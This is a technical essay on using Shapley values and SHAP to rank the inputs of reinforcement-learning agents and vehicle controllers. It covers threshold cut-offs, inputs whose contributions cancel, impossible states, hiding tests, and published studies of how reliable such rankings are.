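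The driving-commentary study justifies its 50% rule on the grounds that an explanation should select among competing causes. In one scene, the car stops at a red light behind a stationary vehicle, and the explanation mentions only the light. The study's explainer is a set of decision trees that predicts a car's action from annotated video, not a reinforcement-learning agent. Twenty licensed drivers rated explanations for 12 clips. On average, 14 drivers judged an explanation of a stop fully correct, compared with about two for a change to the right lane. The ratings reflect the model's mistakes as well as the cut-off, and the study didn't compare 50% with any other value.

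*Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025) applies its threshold to the agents' performance. In a simulated city, each agent controls a radio link between two vehicles and chooses its frequency band and transmission power. With four links, each agent has 24 inputs, which describe signal strength and interference. The method ranks the inputs by mean absolute SHAP score and masks them one by one, lowest first. It stops when the average reward changes by at least a threshold Δ, then discards the inputs masked before that step and trains new agents on the rest.

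The paper sets the minimum-importance threshold, Δ, between 1% and 10% of average performance so that the method keeps only some of the inputs. When Δ was 2 or less (apparently in per cent), performance didn't fall and even improved slightly. Above 2, the method discarded nine of the 24 inputs, or about 38%, and performance dropped. The paper's range therefore includes some thresholds that reduce performance.

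Testing performance is a sounder basis for removing inputs than a score alone, but the result depends on how the test is done. The method masks an input by replacing it with the variance of its recorded values, which is in squared units and may be far from any real reading. Rare failures can also have little effect on average reward. If masking an input reduced the reward to zero in one step out of 200, average performance would fall by 0.5%, which is below even a 1% threshold.

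The paper also applies a softmax to the scores before averaging them over the agents. This doesn't harm its performance test, but it would distort a threshold based on shares. In the braking example, the softmax gives the obstacle 43.9%, the road 29.4% and the battery 26.6%. The battery's share without the softmax is 6.7%, so the softmax would lift it above a 20% threshold.

### What a shortened list leaves out

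In the braking example, a 10% share threshold removes the battery, the only input that weighed against braking. The two remaining values add up to 0.70, so a reader who adds them to the baseline of 0.20 gets a braking probability of 0.90 instead of the actual 0.85.

Recalculating the shares after filtering makes the problem worse. The obstacle would get 78.6% and the road 21.4%. These add up to 100%, so readers couldn't tell from the shares that anything is missing.

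The total of a shortened list can also differ from the forecast based on the listed inputs alone. If only the obstacle remains, its score and the baseline add up to 0.75, but the characteristic function gives 0.70 when only the obstacle is known. The two values differ because the obstacle's score includes half of its interaction with the wet road, which is no longer on the list.

Inputs that each score below the threshold can together account for much of the change in the output. Suppose one input is worth 0.40 and 20 others are worth 0.02 each. A 5% threshold keeps only the first input and omits half of the total change. Adding a line for the omitted inputs solves this, but the line must give both their net total and the sum of their absolute values, because positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, four omitted inputs worth 0.04, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 have a net total of zero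 and an absolute total of 0.16.

### A zero score can hide an influence

Lowering the threshold doesn't help when an input's contributions cancel. Suppose a vehicle has two inputs, speed and distance, and the characteristic function gives these braking probabilities:

| Known inputs | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Speed | 0.3 |
| Distance | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The two Shapley values are:

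$$\phi_{\text{speed}}=\tfrac12(0.3-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.6)=0\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.3)=0.3$$

Learning the speed lowers the probability of braking by 0.2 when the distance is unknown and raises it by 0.2 when the distance is known, so the changes average to a Shapley value of zero. Any positive threshold therefore removes the speed from the explanation. It would be wrong to say that the vehicle braked because of the distance alone, since the speed raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 when the distance was known.

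The nullity axiom doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't say that every input with a zero score is irrelevant.

An analyst who samples orders can detect the problem without further sampling by averaging the absolute values of the recorded changes for each input. This gives 0.2 for the speed and 0.3 for the distance. These averages don't add up to the change in the output, so they can't replace the Shapley values, but the analyst can use them to identify low-scoring inputs that moved the output substantially.

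### Duplicate and rarely used inputs

Duplicate sensors can all fall below the threshold because they split their credit. Suppose five sensors that always agree are jointly worth 0.60, and an independent input is worth 0.20. Under the conditional rule, the sensors split their credit equally, so each gets 0.12, or 15% of the total, while the independent input gets 25%. A 20% threshold removes all five sensors and leaves only the independent input, which accounts for a quarter of the change.

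The marginal rule can produce the same result if, for example, the controller averages the five readings. A 90% cumulative threshold avoids this here by keeping all six inputs. Scoring the sensors as a group is better, because the group gets 75% and ranks first.

A threshold on global scores can remove the inputs that matter most in an emergency. As the previous section showed, a detector that scores 0.9 in 1% of states and zero elsewhere has a mean absolute score of 0.009, so it ranks below an input that changes every decision by 0.02. If the only other inputs had global scores of 0.30 and 0.02, the detector would have 2.7% of the total, and a 5% threshold would remove it.

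The analyst could report how often each input's local score passes the threshold, which would reveal the detector because its score passes in 1% of states. The analyst could also report each input's largest local score, or make a separate list for emergencies. All of these methods need enough emergencies in the sample, and a random sample of 100 states has about a 37% chance of containing none.

### When a small global score justifies removing an input

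An engineer can safely discard an input if the agent's output never depends on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues formalize this condition by requiring that any two states that agree on all the other inputs produce the same output. They then ask whether a small global score under the marginal rule is enough to show that the input meets this condition.

Their counterexample has two inputs and data that lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first input, yet that input's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because the marginal rule also evaluates the function off the ring, where the data don't constrain its values. Because Shapley values are linear in the function's outputs, a linear program could find suitable outputs. It constrained the first input's Shapley values to zero on the ring while making the output depend on that input as strongly as possible.

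The same thing can happen with only four real states. Suppose a vehicle sets its engine force, in kilonewtons, from its speed and the slope of the road:

| Slope | Slow | Medium speed | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 (never occurs) | 3 | 6 (never occurs) |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 (never occurs) | 2 |
| Steep | 0 (never occurs) | 3 | 6 (never occurs) |

The four states that do occur are equally common. On a moderate slope, the vehicle applies 4 kilonewtons when it is slow and 2 when it is fast, so it plainly uses its speed. When it is slow on a moderate slope, the marginal rule gives 3 with nothing known, 2 with only the speed known, 3 with only the slope known and 4 with both. The scores are:

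$$\phi_{\text{speed}}=\tfrac12(2-3)+\tfrac12(4-3)=0\qquad \phi_{\text{slope}}=\tfrac12(3-3)+\tfrac12(4-2)=1$$

Speed also scores zero in the other three real states, so its global score is zero, while the slope's is 0.5. This failure is more serious than the earlier one with a radar and a lidar that always agree. That controller could do without the radar in every state that occurs, because the lidar supplies the same information, whereas this one couldn't choose between 4 and 2 kilonewtons without the speed reading.

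The artificial states that revealed the radar's influence also solve this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues score the inputs at every point in what they call the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that the inputs take individually, including combinations that never occur together. In the engine example, this is all nine cells. They prove that the output is independent of an input throughout the extended support if and only if that input's Shapley value is zero at every point in it.

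The proof splits the Shapley value into two averages:

$$\phi_i=A_i f-B_i f$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub> f* averages the values of coalitions that contain input *i*, and *B<sub>i</sub> f* averages those that don't. *B<sub>i</sub> f* can't depend on input *i*, because input *i* is unknown in it. If the Shapley value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so *A<sub>i</sub> f* can't depend on input *i* either. The hard part is showing that *A<sub>i</sub>* is invertible, meaning that no two different functions give the same average. Since *A<sub>i</sub>* turns functions that don't depend on input *i* into functions that don't depend on it, invertibility implies that *f* doesn't depend on input *i*.

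Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so they also prove a version for small ones. It applies to outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. Let 𝔼* be an average over the extended distribution, in which each input keeps its usual frequencies but varies independently of the others. If input *i* has a mean absolute score of at most *ε* over this distribution, then some function *g* that doesn't use the input satisfies

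$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]<n^2\varepsilon$$

where *n* is the number of inputs.

The bound is too loose to support most cut-offs that people use. To guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01, *ε* must be at most 0.0011 for an agent with three inputs and 0.00004 for one with 16. With 16 inputs and a score above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, because the bound exceeds 0.25 and even a function that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Discarding an input with a larger score may well be harmless, but the theorem doesn't show it.

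The remedy is easy to apply and needs no changes to the SHAP software. The analyst shuffles each input's recorded values, as before, and uses the shuffled states both as the states to score and as the reference set. In the engine example, the four combinations of slow or fast with gentle or steep make up a quarter of the shuffled states on average. Speed has a score of −2 or 2 in each of them, which raises its global score from 0 to 0.5.

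A similar guarantee covers KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. This guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates aren't close to the true Shapley values.

The guarantee has two further gaps for an agent. The error is averaged over shuffled states, and if the inputs are strongly correlated, only a small fraction of these may be real states. If that fraction is 1%, a mean squared error of 0.001 over the shuffled states could hide an error as high as 0.1 over the real ones. An agent's errors can also build up, because a slightly different action leads to a different next state. An engineer should therefore run the reduced agent before relying on it.

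Shuffling can also lead to keeping an input that could be removed. If a policy responds to an input only in combinations that never occur, the shuffled score will still count against removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the method to people who already use SHAP to remove inputs, but don't recommend it as a first choice because better methods exist.

These results do not justify dropping an input from the explanation of a single decision. The theorems require scores from the whole extended support, and a single low score can result from contributions that cancel, as in the speed and distance example. An input with a small global score can still be decisive in a few states, and the decision under investigation may have been made in one of them.

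### Choosing and reporting a cut-off

For a single decision, the following procedure guards against most of these errors:

1. Group inputs that duplicate one another before scoring them.
2. Choose the smallest change in the output that would matter to the reader, and use it as a raw threshold. Do this before looking at the scores, so that nobody can set the threshold to hide an awkward input.
3. Compare the threshold with each score's uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.10, an estimate of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.02, the true value could easily be on either side. Draw more samples or label the input as undecided.
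4. Check the inputs below the threshold for contributions that cancel, and keep any whose average absolute contribution exceeds it.
5. If the omitted inputs have a large absolute total, lower the threshold. If the list is then too long, cap its length and say so.
6. Halve and double the threshold to see how the list changes.

For a global list, the analyst should also look for inputs with large scores in a few states. Before removing an input from the agent, the analyst also needs the shuffled scores and a test of the agent without that input.

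*State2Explanation* (2023) provides a precedent for varying the threshold. It explains the moves of a simulated lunar lander with concepts such as tilt, and uses thresholds to filter out some of the concepts. It plots the fraction of concepts removed at different thresholds and finds that the ones it chose lie near the bend in each curve. It treats this as only partial support for its choices and calls for user studies of explanations produced with different thresholds.

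For the braking decision, with a threshold of 0.10 in the probability of braking, the report could look like this:

| Item | Contribution to the probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 |
| Close obstacle | +0.55 |
| Wet road | +0.15 |
| One omitted input (absolute total 0.05) | −0.05 |
| Actual output | 0.85 |

Halving the threshold to 0.05 would return the battery to the list, and doubling it to 0.20 would remove the wet road. The obstacle stays in the list at all three thresholds. If a language model writes the explanation, it should receive the whole table and an instruction not to describe the omitted input as unused.

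## Testing whether the ranking matches what the agent uses

A ranking can mislead an analyst about what drives the agent, even if the analyst calculates it exactly and reports every choice behind it. The most direct test is to alter the top-ranked inputs and see what the agent does. The analyst can change an input slightly, or hide it by replacing it with an average or a value from another state.

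### Hiding inputs and measuring the action

In the braking example, the ranking by size is the obstacle, the wet road and the low battery. The table shows the probability of braking as an analyst hides the inputs in that order, in the reverse order and in a random order (averaged over all six orders):

| Inputs hidden | Top-ranked first | Random order | Bottom-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
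| One | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Hiding the obstacle changes the agent's behaviour far more than hiding a random input does, so the ranking passes the test. The other two columns are controls. If hiding the bottom-ranked input disrupted the agent's behaviour as much as hiding the top-ranked one, the test would show only that the agent handles altered states badly.

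These figures and the scores come from the same characteristic function, so they were likely to agree. Replacing the hidden readings in a different way, or overwriting them while the agent runs in a simulator, gives more independent evidence.

### Measuring the return

An analyst can also hide an input for a whole episode and compare the agent's return with its usual return. This shows whether the agent needs the input to succeed, rather than whether the input affects its actions.

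A model that matches an agent's actions more often than another model can still earn a much lower return, because a few different actions at critical moments can matter more than hundreds of others. *ReShap* trained simple models to imitate an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression chose the same action in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return.

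An input can have a tiny average effect on a robot's actions and still be essential. If hiding the input causes an unrecoverable mistake in 0.5% of steps, the robot has less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

### Why a hiding test inherits the problem of impossible states

A hidden input needs a replacement value, so a hiding test faces the same choice of rule as the Shapley calculation. Take the vehicle whose radar and lidar always agree, and suppose that both report an obstacle. If the analyst draws hidden readings from the reference set without regard to the known ones, the probability of braking falls by these amounts:

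| Policy | Marginal scores: radar, lidar | Hide radar | Hide lidar | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brake if both | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brake if either | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The test separates these policies by giving the vehicle sensor readings that disagree, which never happens in its driving record. If the analyst allows only replacements that match the other sensor, the hidden radar reading is always replaced with "obstacle". The vehicle's decision then stays the same under any policy, so the test can't show which sensor the vehicle follows.

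The last row also shows that a failed test doesn't prove the scores are wrong. Hiding one input measures only one of the contributions that its Shapley value averages. Either sensor can replace the other, so hiding one has no effect, even though the vehicle depends on the pair. Hiding correlated inputs together as well as separately would reveal this dependence.

### Six agents with one input hidden

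In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues ran this kind of test on six trained agents. One lands the simulated spacecraft, and the others move simulated robots, such as a swimmer and a one-legged hopper. Each agent sets several continuous actions at once, such as the torques on a robot's joints.

To get one global score per input, they averaged its absolute SHAP values over *N* states, divided the result for each action by that action's standard deviation *σ<sub>a</sub>*, and averaged over the *A* actions:

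$$I_j=\frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma_a}\left(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}|\phi_{j,a}(s_k)|\right)$$

They computed these scores with KernelSHAP for 1,000 states, using another 1,000 states as the reference set. Then, for each input, they ran 100 episodes with that input replaced by its average value and recorded the average return. If the agent relies most on its high-scoring inputs, replacing them should produce the lowest returns, and the correlation between score and return should be close to −1.

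| Task | Inputs | Actions | Usual return | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 279 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | −0.56 | 31% |
| Half cheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

For the swimmer and the lander, the scores were a good guide to how much damage hiding an input would do. For the walker, the ant and the half cheetah, a general trend remained, but hiding a low-scoring input often did more damage than hiding a higher-scoring one. These correlations measure how closely the points follow a straight line, so one or two extreme inputs can change them a lot. A rank correlation would test the ranking more directly.

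For the hopper, the scores did not help predict how much hiding an input would lower the return, because hiding any of its 11 inputs caused almost the same collapse. An analyst who had hidden only the top-ranked input would have seen this collapse and might have taken it as strong support for the ranking.

Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new hoppers, each without one of the inputs. Most reached a return of around 3,000 or more. The exceptions were those trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. Most of the inputs are therefore not individually necessary for the task, even though the original agent failed when any one of them was fixed at its average. That agent may have relied on every reading, or it may have been unable to handle a fixed reading while the rest of its body moved. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because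 a fixed joint angle combined with normal readings from the other joints can be an impossible state.

In recordings of the other agents, when hiding a low-scoring input caused a low return, either the robot fell over or a reading left its permitted range and the simulator ended the episode. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that scores and returns disagree more often in tasks where failure is sudden and irreversible, such as controlling a hopper, which can fall, than in tasks such as controlling a swimmer, which can't.

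Engelhardt and colleagues also suggest that SHAP's inability to handle interactions between inputs may be responsible. This is only partly right, since Shapley values include interactions but divide them among the inputs involved. A simpler explanation is that the scores describe changes in the action, while the test measures the return. Computing scores for the return would help decide between these explanations, but Engelhardt and colleagues leave this to future work because it takes more computation.

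Hiding several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one separately did little harm. Low ranks are therefore poor evidence that an engineer can remove a whole group of inputs.

The average return can also be misleading. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of the swimmer's front tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, so the average described neither kind. The swimmer has to push its rear joint to the side opposite the tip. Without the angle, it could still observe that the tip had stopped turning, but not which side it was on. If it guessed correctly, it swam on, and otherwise it came to a standstill.

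### Repeating the calculation

Changing one choice at a time and recalculating the scores tests how stable the ranking is. What a change in the ranking means depends on what the analyst varied:

| What the analyst changes | What a different ranking suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling orders or coalitions | The estimates need more samples |
| Another random draw of reference states from the same episodes | The reference set is too small |
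| A different kind of reference state, such as emergencies only | The answer depends on the comparison, and both rankings may be right |
| Marginal rule instead of conditional rule | Correlated inputs affect the result |
| Random seed for training the agent | The two agents may really use different inputs |

A ranking can be the same for every random seed and still be wrong, for example if the analyst explains the wrong output.

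Engelhardt and colleagues tested the size of the reference set. They recorded ten episodes per agent and reduced the recorded states to between 1 and 100, either by random sampling or by grouping similar states into clusters and keeping the cluster centres. They compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 reference states. For the lander, the typical errors, in standard deviations of the action, were roughly

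$$\text{sampling: }0.53\,N^{-0.53}\qquad\text{clustering: }0.54\,N^{-0.83}$$

where *N* is the number of reference states. With 100 states, these formulas give errors of about 0.046 and 0.012. Clustering was more accurate for all six agents and took seconds, while computing the SHAP values could take hours.

They conclude that as few as five reference states can be enough, because the error is then well below the spread of the SHAP values. This standard is too loose for ranking inputs, because with five sampled states the lander's typical error is about 0.23, while the global scores range only from roughly 0 to 0.5. Cluster centres can also combine readings that never occur together. Every reference set came from the same agent's ordinary episodes, so the experiment tested how many states an analyst needs, but not which ones to choose.

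### When an irrelevant input ranks first

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can rank inputs misleadingly. They call an input relevant, as in the earlier example of the nearest car, if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take.

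One of their examples shows why this definition is attractive. It is a function of three yes-or-no inputs, which we can read as the braking policy of a vehicle that follows its radar in fog and its camera otherwise. Suppose it is foggy, the radar reports a clear road and the camera reports an obstacle. The vehicle doesn't brake. The fog and the radar reading guarantee this decision, and the camera belongs to no minimal set of inputs that does. If all combinations of readings are equally likely, the Shapley values for braking are −0.25 for the fog, −0.375 for the radar and 0.125 for the camera. The camera ranks last by absolute value, but it still gets credit although the policy ignores it in fog.

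In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs in which an irrelevant input ranks first. The tree behaves like an alarm that sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of three detectors reports a fault. In the state being explained, the alarm is on, all three detectors are silent and the alarm doesn't sound. All 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely.

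The three silent detectors guarantee that the alarm won't sound, whether or not it is on. If any one of them were unknown, the alarm could sound. The detectors therefore form the only minimal set, and the switch is irrelevant. Its Shapley value comes from these probabilities of the alarm sounding:

| Detectors known to be silent | Switch unknown | Switch known to be on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
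| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so

$$\phi_{\text{switch}}=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{3}{16}+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+0\right)\approx0.172$$

Each detector has a Shapley value of about −0.120. The four values add up to −3/16, as efficiency requires, but the switch has the largest absolute value. A hiding test would support Marques-Silva and Huang, because hiding the switch changes nothing, while hiding one detector raises the probability of the alarm from 0 to 1/2.

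In a check of every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one decision in 61.7% of the functions, and had the largest absolute Shapley value for at least one decision in 1.9%. Each function covers 16 decisions and is counted if even one is affected, so these percentages overstate how common the problem is for a single decision. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in about 10% of the 1,048,544 decisions and ranked first in 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones, so the figures don't show how often the problem arises in trained policies.

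### Replies to the objection

As with the nearest car, Shapley values and minimal sets describe different things. Having the switch on makes the alarm more likely until all three detectors are known to be silent. The objection shows that a high Shapley value doesn't prove the decision required the input, but it doesn't show that the value is wrong as an average change in the expected output.

Ranking by sign puts the detectors first among the reasons for silence, but in about 1.1% of the four-input decisions, an irrelevant input still outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

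Another reply is to correct the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that uses a list of all the minimal sets to give irrelevant inputs a score of zero and relevant ones a nonzero score. They acknowledge that the measure will be difficult to compute for complex models.

Shapley values can also reflect relevance if we change the characteristic function. Let *v(C)* be 1 if the known inputs guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. An input then contributes only when adding it to the known inputs makes them guarantee the decision. This can happen only if the input belongs to some minimal set, so an irrelevant input always scores zero. A relevant input scores above zero because it completes any minimal set it belongs to. In the alarm example, each detector scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0.

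These scores no longer describe how much the output changes. They also require a guarantee that no possible values of the unknown inputs would alter the decision, which is hard to prove for a neural network. For a continuous action, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different decision.

The dispute over impossible states also affects which sensors count as relevant. If a guarantee has to hold only in states that occur, the radar and the lidar are each sufficient, so both are relevant whichever one the vehicle follows. If it has to hold for every combination of readings, only the radar is relevant for a vehicle that follows the radar.

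Huang and Marques-Silva also report that the SHAP package's rankings almost never matched the exact ones for the classifiers they tested. This is a serious warning about relying on approximations, but the size of the mismatch is hard to interpret because their exact values treat every combination of inputs as equally likely. A SHAP calculation with a different reference set would estimate a different quantity.

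### Comparing a ranking with minimal sufficient subsets

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that more than one explanation can be correct even for a trivial model. One of their models rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. They apply it to a review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", which scores 0.9:

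| Word | Shapley value | Drop when only this word is hidden | In the minimal subset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | 0.2 | Yes |
| nice | 0.367 | 0 | No |
| very | 0.116 | 0.2 | Yes |

"Very" and "good" are enough to produce 0.9, so they form the minimal sufficient subset. "Nice" has no effect on this rating, but it ranks second by Shapley value because the model would use it if either of the other words were missing. The minimal subset explains the actual rating, while the Shapley values also reflect what the model would do with less information.

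A minimal subset can mislead too, by leaving out inputs that the model uses. Another model adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. For a beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, the smell and taste scores cancel exactly. The minimal subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance", so a reader wouldn't learn that the model also scored smell and taste. The Shapley values include all three aspects, but they don't show that two of them cancel.

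Hiding words can also change what the remaining ones mean. A third model rates only a beer's smell and assigns each descriptive word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it correctly ignores "horrible" and returns −0.3. But if "Tastes" is hidden, the model assigns "horrible" to the smell. This gives "Tastes" a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar", the word that determines the rating.

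Minimal subsets can go wrong in the same way. For the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", a model that rates only taste uses the first "amazing". When the first is hidden, the second is enough to produce the same rating, so it appears in a minimal subset of its own. The Shapley values handle this case better, with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

Camburu and colleagues test whether a subset of words is sufficient by hiding the other words, which is a weaker condition than the guarantee Huang and Marques-Silva require. The rating is −0.3 when every word except "peculiar" and "smell" is hidden, but these two words don't guarantee that rating, because replacing "Tastes" while leaving "horrible" in place would lower it to −1. An analyst who compares a ranking with a minimal subset should therefore state which kind of sufficiency the subset satisfies.

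For an agent, the comparison is most useful when the two methods disagree. A high-ranked input outside every minimal subset may be a backup, like "nice", or it may rank high because of how the analyst hid the other inputs. The analyst could usually tell which by running the policy on the few coalitions where that input makes a large difference.

### Predicting the response to a changed reading

People often use a score to predict how the agent would react to a different reading. If closeness has a positive score for braking force, for instance, they may expect the vehicle to brake harder if it gets closer. Shapley values don't support this inference. Suppose that two vehicles set their braking force, in kilonewtons, from distance alone, and that the five distances below are equally common:

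| Distance | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Vehicle B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At 20 metres, both vehicles brake with a force of 4, which is 1 above the average, so the distance has a Shapley value of 1 for both. But if the obstacle were 10 metres away, vehicle A would brake harder and vehicle B would brake more gently. The calculation uses no impossible states, and more sampling wouldn't distinguish the vehicles because the scores are already exact.

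*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result. In the worst case, a person who sees only the scores can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model responds to changes near the state being explained. The result applies to methods whose scores add up to the change in the output and are linear in the model, as Shapley values are. It also requires a class of models flexible enough that their behavior near that state can differ while the scores stay the same, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

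The theorem depends on the flexibility condition. If the analyst knows that the policy is linear and that the inputs' averages are fixed, an input's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its average. Dividing by that distance gives the coefficient, which determines how the policy responds to any change in that input. The theorem also doesn't imply that scores are always uninformative about trained networks, many of which may respond more regularly than vehicle B.

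An analyst who has access to the policy can avoid the problem by testing the policy directly. Running each vehicle once more with a distance of 10 metres answers the question that the Shapley value left open.

### How people read the scores

Even researchers who know the method well can misread correct scores. In their 2023 conference paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's x and y coordinates in a simulated taxi game, then interpreted the swapped values. Their later paper corrects the mistake and adds that the original discussion wasn't entirely wrong, but had considered only some of the combinations of inputs that a Shapley value averages. Apparently, a plausible explanation based on a few combinations was enough to make the wrong values look reasonable.

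It is better to treat an interpretation as a hypothesis and test it. When Beechey and colleagues explained their Minesweeper agent's return, some unopened squares containing mines had negative scores. One possible reason was that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They checked this by computing each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square. The unopened squares contributed positively, which supports the explanation, although the original scores didn't establish it.

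A sign change in a plot of scores over time can also be misread as a change in an input's role. In Engelhardt and colleagues' swimmer, the sideways velocity of the front tip has a large positive score for one joint's torque, then suddenly a large negative one. The sign changes because the torque has switched direction. The velocity contributes strongly in the direction of the torque both before and after the switch. Plotting the action above the scores makes this easy to see.

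User studies could show how often such mistakes happen, but only if they test the scores themselves. *ReShap* recruited 50 people for a study of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw game states and a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their accuracy and response times over four questions, and participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

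The study tests whether people can follow a decision tree, not whether a Shapley ranking helps them understand an agent. The tree was trained on the agent's states and actions, without using the SHAP scores. The study didn't compare participants with a group that saw a ranking or a group that saw no explanation. The questions are also hard to match to the published tree. They list values in the thousands for inputs 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example uses inputs 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

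A study of rankings could instead show some participants the ranked inputs and others only the state and the action. Both groups would then predict what the agent does when one input changes, and the experimenters could check every answer by running the policy.
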